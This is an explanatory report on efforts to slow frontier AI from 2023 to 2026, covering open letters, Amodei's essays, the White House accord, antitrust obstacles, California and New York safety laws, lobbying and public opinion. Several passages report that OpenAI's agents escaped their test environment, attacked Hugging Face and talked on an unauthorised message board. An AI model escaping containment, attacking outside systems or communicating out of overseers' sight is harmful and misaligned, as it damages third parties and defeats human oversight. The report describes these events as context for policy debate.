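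Export controls hold back the followers and may slightly speed up the frontier. A chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China goes to another buyer, usually an American one, and Amazon has said that it will not have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. Opposition to data centres directly affects the frontier companies, and if it succeeded on a large scale, it would shrink the lead that the controls protect. It also favours companies that already own large sites over those that still need to build them.

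Amodei argues that chip export controls could make American companies less afraid to slow down by increasing their lead over China. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, nobody had a clear answer. American models have stayed months ahead, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. If no lead ever feels large enough, the controls will slow Chinese companies without persuading American ones to slow down.

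## Open letters and calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners and researchers began asking AI companies to slow down in March 2023, and by 2026 the companies' own staff and one of their chief executives had joined them. The later appeals got more response, but by then the models were far more capable and had begun to cause accidents, so it is hard to tell how much the appeals themselves achieved.

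### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including prominent AI researchers and executives.

Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his opinion on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). A month later he announced his own AI company, xAI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the problem one of collective action and saw the letter as a conversation starter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn people about AI, rejected the pause for much the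 same reason: he thought the research would then happen in China.

No frontier company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so if every developer had stopped for six months, it would have fallen behind its trend by a factor of about 2.2. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to the whole period since 2020, so a halt of that size probably did not happen. A three-week delay would have left compute only about 9% below trend, too little to notice because models are released at irregular intervals.

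A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He pointed instead to "a flurry of regulatory activity", including President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the European Union's AI Act. The letter cannot have started all of this, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT had made AI an urgent topic for most governments before the letter. The summit did concentrate on the dangers of frontier models, which were the letter's subject, so the letter may have influenced what politicians worried about. It probably had almost no effect on the pace of progress.

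Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a delay in 2023 would have pushed back later models too, at least until companies made up the lost time. Some of the six months might therefore still have been available in 2026, when Amodei wanted more time.

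### Two statements with different demands

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton. Signing did not commit them to any specific action, and none of them announced a slowdown. Britain announced its AI summit eight days later, but the prime minister had met the three executives the week before the statement, so he was already interested in the subject.

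In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more: a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within days, including Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the frontier companies did not. Google released Gemini 3 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two months. The ban would not have covered either model, but neither company announced a change in its plans for later ones.

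### The intrusion and the staff letter

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that governments and developers should be able to jointly slow or temporarily halt dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The idea became more urgent in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on Astra, its next model.

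On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,100 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of doing so later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

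This modest request helps explain the number of signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the drafters distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" and did not explicitly mention the danger of extinction. Researchers could therefore sign whether they thought a slowdown was premature or overdue.

Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Google repeated its general commitment to safety, and Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In the race models, this common knowledge can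 slow a race only if developers can also check on one another, and the signatories were still asking for a way to do that.

More than 50 companies had recently given Washington different advice in a letter arguing that models with downloadable weights are essential to American leadership, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The Trump administration had also already delayed frontier models, for national security reasons, in the two months before the slowdown letter. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6. These interventions held back releases more visibly than any open letter had.

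In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause. He quoted policies in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop under certain conditions, and argued that those conditions now applied. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had just invoked its policy's "critical" risk threshold for its model Astra. The company restricted access to Astra, but Altman still intended to release it soon.

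### Amodei's first essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and his warning reached people who had never followed AI safety. The singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers posted about it, according to ChinaTalk. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

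His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and address the difficulty of verifying them.

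Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Altman promised to let evaluators in and said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without slowing capability progress inside the companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse a slowdown in his response, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will not buy dangerous products.

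Some of this cooperation predated the essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within days of the essay's publication, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. So Amodei may have been publicising a change of mind that his rivals already shared, rather than causing one.

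### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown the next day because he feared losing the lead over China. Soon afterwards he called the danger "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Sacks was right that each company was free to slow down, but a company that does so alone may lose its lead. The second step of Amodei's plan was meant to prevent that.

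The White House was more receptive to the first step. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that giving independent observers access to models could set an example for the private sector, according to *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* in The Business Times.

According to Alberto, China's state-run newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of AI governance. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep the export controls on chips. But the two governments were willing to discuss accidents. In his second essay, Amodei praises the White House for the steps towards an incident hotline with China that it announced around a state visit that September.

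### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check this again, and a board committee is to oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

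Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or shared method of testing. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

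On the same day, OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products, and the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Advice from insiders clearly does not always work, but only a day earlier OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened after executives dismissed the first warnings and before the company halted the rollout, and it probably made the second group of researchers easier to believe.

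Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December to set dates, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The dates make broken promises easier to notice, but the White House announced no penalty for breaking them.

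### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But some kinds, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors simply to restrict output, are illegal whatever the companies' reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could fall into this second group, in which case a safety argument would be unlikely to make it legal. The firm considers it less risky for companies to invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own timetable. But companies would then have no assurance that their rivals would slow down too.

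Antitrust lawyers disagree about how much legal risk a coordinated slowdown carries. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have created a problem for themselves by speaking of a slowdown instead of common safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, counters that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. There is a discouraging precedent in Europe, where carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

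On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow down. Their complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which they cite as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

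AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Companies also lacked general guidance, because the Biden administration had withdrawn the official guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and the Trump administration had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

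The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has suggested a way to address the antitrust problem without going through Congress. Section 708 of the 1950 Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Hammond would use it to let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays. This would still need an administration that wanted a slowdown, so the antitrust problem is partly political. Antitrust law also doesn't explain why a company fails to act alone, since it restricts only agreements between companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work in 2026.

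### Proposals for a speed limit

In November 2026, two frontier companies made more specific proposals. OpenAI published an argument by Jakub Pachocki for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level until safety research had reached a named milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers would then set the next limit.

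Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Companies train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. Probably the most serious problem is that loss misses progress made after pretraining, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would still have allowed all the improvement up to GPT-5.2. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to that of a pause.

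In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei moved from voluntary coordination towards legislation. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. thezvi notes that Amodei treats these as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Amodei also announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own, including postponing the training run.

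### What the campaigners got

The table compares the main requests with the position in early December 2026.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| An immediate pause (2023 letter; Sanders, 2026) | No company or government agreed to a general pause |
| A ban on superintelligence (2025 statement) | No ban in the United States, and the White House vowed to win the race |
| Evaluators inside companies (Amodei) | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, but had not given them an employee's full access |
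| Independent audits (Amodei's second essay) | Six companies had already promised to hire auditors, with no common method or penalty |
| Coordination between companies (Amodei) | Regular meetings on standards, but no antitrust exemption |
| International tools for pacing (staff letter) | Steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Limits on speed (Amodei and OpenAI) | Proposals, and temporary delays that companies chose for themselves |

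Companies and the government made their largest concessions on measures that slowed development least. Hiring an auditor costs money, and working with an evaluator means sharing some confidential information, but neither stops a training run. Releases also continued. Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The easy concessions could still prove important. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and in the race models, restraint often fails because rivals cannot see it. But evaluators could become a substitute for a slowdown if politicians decide, as Sacks did, that the companies have done their part.

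### Whom a slowdown would serve

Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which a leading company obtains rules that hold back newer rivals. He has also described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that wants a pretext for a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but does not want Anthropic's chief executive to set the pace, noting that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", an objection that hardly fits with Sacks's.

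A fixed limit on AI capability would hurt the leading developer most, while a limit on the rate of progress could protect its lead. OpenAI has a base model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, and Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is at about 0.82. If every developer had to stop at 0.70, OpenAI would reach the limit first and Microsoft could catch up. If the rule instead capped how fast each company could lower its log-perplexity, Microsoft would stay behind.

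Audits raise a different problem, because a company with billions in revenue can afford them more easily than a start-up can. If Congress required them of every developer, the most widely accepted request would also be the most open to Sacks's charge. Lawmakers and smaller companies have raised a similar worry about the antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

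The support is also broader than one would expect if the two leaders had plotted it. Musk runs a competitor that was behind both, and the staff letter had signatories at Meta, Google and Thinking Machines. Some of these supporters may have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, so their support does not prove that they were disinterested. But people at both leading and trailing companies asked for a rule, and the same rule cannot give each group an advantage over the other.

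### Why 2026 was different

Part of the difference between 2023 and 2026 is that the requests became easier to accept. The pause letter asked every developer to stop at once, whereas the staff letter asked a government to help develop tools for later use. Amodei asked for a slowdown, but his rivals immediately adopted only his proposal for evaluators.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the most convincing of the other explanations. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that people in the mainstream media had long dismissed warnings about AI as speculative, and that many changed their minds after a real attack on a company. OpenAI paused some of its training because of the intrusion, and Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But in June, before the intrusion, Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause because AI was speeding up its own development. The two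 causes are also connected, since the models of 2023 could not have carried out such an attack.

Warnings from insiders were not enough by themselves. Three chief executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and kept competing as before. In 2026, insiders could describe what was happening in their own companies. More than a thousand did so together, which made them harder to replace or to dismiss as eccentrics.

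Public anger probably mattered more to politicians than to the companies. Sun thinks resentment of data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI during August and September, though she doubts AI is among voters' top five concerns. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) called AI a major election-year issue. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections and about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, so electoral worries are a plausible reason for the change. The companies' commercial interest in caution had also grown. As Sacks pointed out, a company may have to pay if its product causes a damaging cyberattack, which gives it a reason to accept audits and internal controls even without public appeals.

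Comparing events before and after each appeal cannot separate these causes, because there are only a handful of appeals and the same accident can prompt both a letter and the action that follows it. If OpenAI had paused its training in August instead of July, people might have credited the staff letter with the pause.

If the essay had a real effect, it was most likely the adoption of evaluators. When Amodei proposed them, no other frontier company had such a scheme. Altman adopted the idea the same day, a White House adviser praised it the next day, and a looser version was in the accord 17 days after the essay. The intrusion explains why all of them wanted to do something that September, but not why they chose this measure. An appeal may therefore have the most influence when it gives worried people a specific proposal they can adopt quickly, and so far no proposal for a speed limit has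 been both specific and quick to adopt.

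## Laws, lobbying and public opinion

A law can bind every developer, including those that never signed an open letter or joined the voluntary White House accord. It could therefore remove the fear of losing to a less careful rival, at least within one country. But a bill must first pass the legislature, and companies can lobby for changes at every stage. California offers the best record of how this process affects expert advice, because its lawmakers considered two versions of the same idea within two years.

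### The bill California vetoed

In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

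Lawmakers softened California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, before they passed it. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amended bill let the state fine a developer only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. It also dropped a planned new regulator and required developers to specify their tests before release instead of before training. Anthropic suggested some of these amendments, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill, while OpenAI still opposed it.

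Experts were also divided over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of image recognition, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science".

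### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics for that evidence. Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, led the group. Ramirez (2025), in *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, lists four main points from their draft: companies should disclose risks, independent third parties should evaluate models, the law should protect whistleblowers, and the state should consider a system for reporting harmful models. The final version, published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), left out one of the main elements of SB 1047, companies' legal liability for harm. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complain that the report barely considered the issue.

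Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. In July 2025, a committee of the state assembly added a requirement for yearly audits to reflect the experts' advice. The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed this requirement in early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the two bills. Its figures for SB 1047's fines and reporting deadline come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

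| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required of developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, mostly only after actual harm |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
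| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Dangerous models | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Duties before training | Safety plan and means of shutdown | None | None |

The law adopted one of the experts' four main points, disclosure, almost in full. It adopted whistleblower protection and incident reporting in a narrower form and made independent evaluation optional, so a developer only has to state how far it used outside evaluators. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a frontier company. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

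The important difference between SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed, is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers. His stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, because the new law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its revenue test exempts even more developers from the main duties.

One of the cuts mattered within a year. The July draft required a report when a developer lost control of a model and this damaged somebody's property or financial interests. The final law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The earlier wording might well have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but the law as signed probably did not.

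### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. OpenAI and an industry-funded campaign group asked Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's SB 53. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, she sent lawmakers a draft that replaced their entire text with language taken almost word for word from the California law. The sponsors won back some stronger provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the act, now modelled on California's weakened bill, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January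 2027.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although the code of practice explaining how to meet them came out two months late. The Act delayed the European Commission's power to fine developers until August 2026 and gave them until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

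The main dispute in Washington has been over pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to pre-empt state laws through that year's defence bill also failed. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November 2026. Later that month, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

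### After the hackings

On 22 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as a reversal on a law OpenAI had opposed. *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (Diario TI) calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53. But OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047, so its attitude to binding state rules did change.

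Four days before making the request, OpenAI had announced that it was already monitoring its models more widely. The amendment would therefore have required little change from OpenAI and would mainly have made its rivals do the same.

Newsom also changed his mind. In September, he ordered a review of several ideas from the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes this to public alarm after the hackings and Jacob Coxon's resignation. He had also just signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, but that an audit can reduce a company's liability.

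On 18 November, a panel of four experts recommended mandatory audits, incident reports within 48 hours, protection for contractors who report dangers, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. All four resemble provisions that lawmakers had cut or Newsom had vetoed. The hackings revived the debate, and proposals were already available from the earlier advice. An expert recommendation that seems to have failed may therefore have an effect years later, provided something frightening happens in the meantime.

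Anthropic's demands also grew. In 2024, it wanted less enforcement before harm occurred. By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, modeled on aviation safety. Amodei wrote that transparency laws had earlier "felt like all that was possible."

### Whether any law limits the pace

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly affects | Limit on pace |
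|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | None |
| California's auditor laws | Signed, with later deadlines | Testing, if a company chooses an audit | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Disclosure | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible | Disclosure, testing and release | None |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | Disclosure and testing | None, but reports on AI-accelerated research |
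| California panel's advice | Not yet a bill | Disclosure, testing and release | Possible cap on AI-accelerated research |

None of the laws in the table limits how fast a company may improve its models. American export controls on chips slow some developers, but only foreign ones. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, which could make the next training run less attractive. The company could still use the model internally to build a better one.

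SB 53 could restrict training in one indirect way. A large developer must comply with the safety plan it publishes, so California's attorney general could enforce a promise in that plan to stop training under certain conditions. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The risk of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less.

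California's panel came closest to proposing a limit on the pace of AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel recommended a power to cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI. The panel also wanted companies to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which a regulator would need to know to enforce such a cap. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, who promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" but did not mention the cap.

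### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The sums committed to elections were soon far larger. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* cites a New York Times report that Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million in 2025 to two super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. One of them, Leading the Future, also received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and raised $125 million that year. Anthropic, a frontier company and the best-funded advocate of regulation, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

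Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the super PACs appeared shortly before SB 53 lost its audit requirement. The timing suggests pressure, but nobody has established who asked for which change. San Francisco Public Press requested the records but received only letters to committees, because the law allows the legislature to withhold direct communication with Wiener's office. His staff confirmed discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic.

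Some advocates of regulation also accepted the companies' arguments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended narrower whistleblower protection on the grounds that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Companies may win concessions like this through persuasion as much as through money.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were seeking influence and how they went about it. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer what policymakers discuss. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence over academics and nine described control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews help identify channels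 of influence, but 17 people's impressions cannot show how much any channel changed a law.

Industry has also lost important fights. The 99-to-1 vote went against the technology companies that wanted pre-emption, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a trade group had asked him to veto it. In November 2026, voters elected Wiener to Congress. Companies have had more success weakening bills than stopping them, perhaps because few voters notice when a bill loses an audit clause.

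### What the public wants and whether lawmakers listen

Most Americans favour AI regulation even if it slows development. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted fast development even with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. The institute campaigns for such a ban. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, 58% of 5,410 adults and a similar share of 1,013 AI experts (56%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

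Poll answers depend heavily on wording when people know little about a proposal. In 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls on SB 1047 and found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support using a question that mentioned "state bureaucrats", fines on small start-ups and the loss of jobs. Neither result reliably predicts how people would vote after a real debate.

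In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about data centres' effect on electricity bills.

Experiments give some evidence that information reaches legislators. In 2023, the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff reported a test in which they and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some received expert information, some a story and some only a description of the think tank. Legislators who received expert information were more likely to open the linked material than those who received only the description, but stories worked about as well. The study measured legislators'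 interest and did not measure how they voted.

The closest evidence on how public opinion affects legislators' votes comes from subjects other than AI. Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave the local results to a random selection of state legislators, who then voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 national policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups. The two studies suggest that public opinion counts most when legislators know what their own voters think and organised interests are not lobbying hard against it. AI companies do lobby hard, but the hackings and the election have made voters' views harder for legislators to miss.

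### Asking a court to stop development

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for legislators. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups are seeking much stricter limits than any law in force imposes. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

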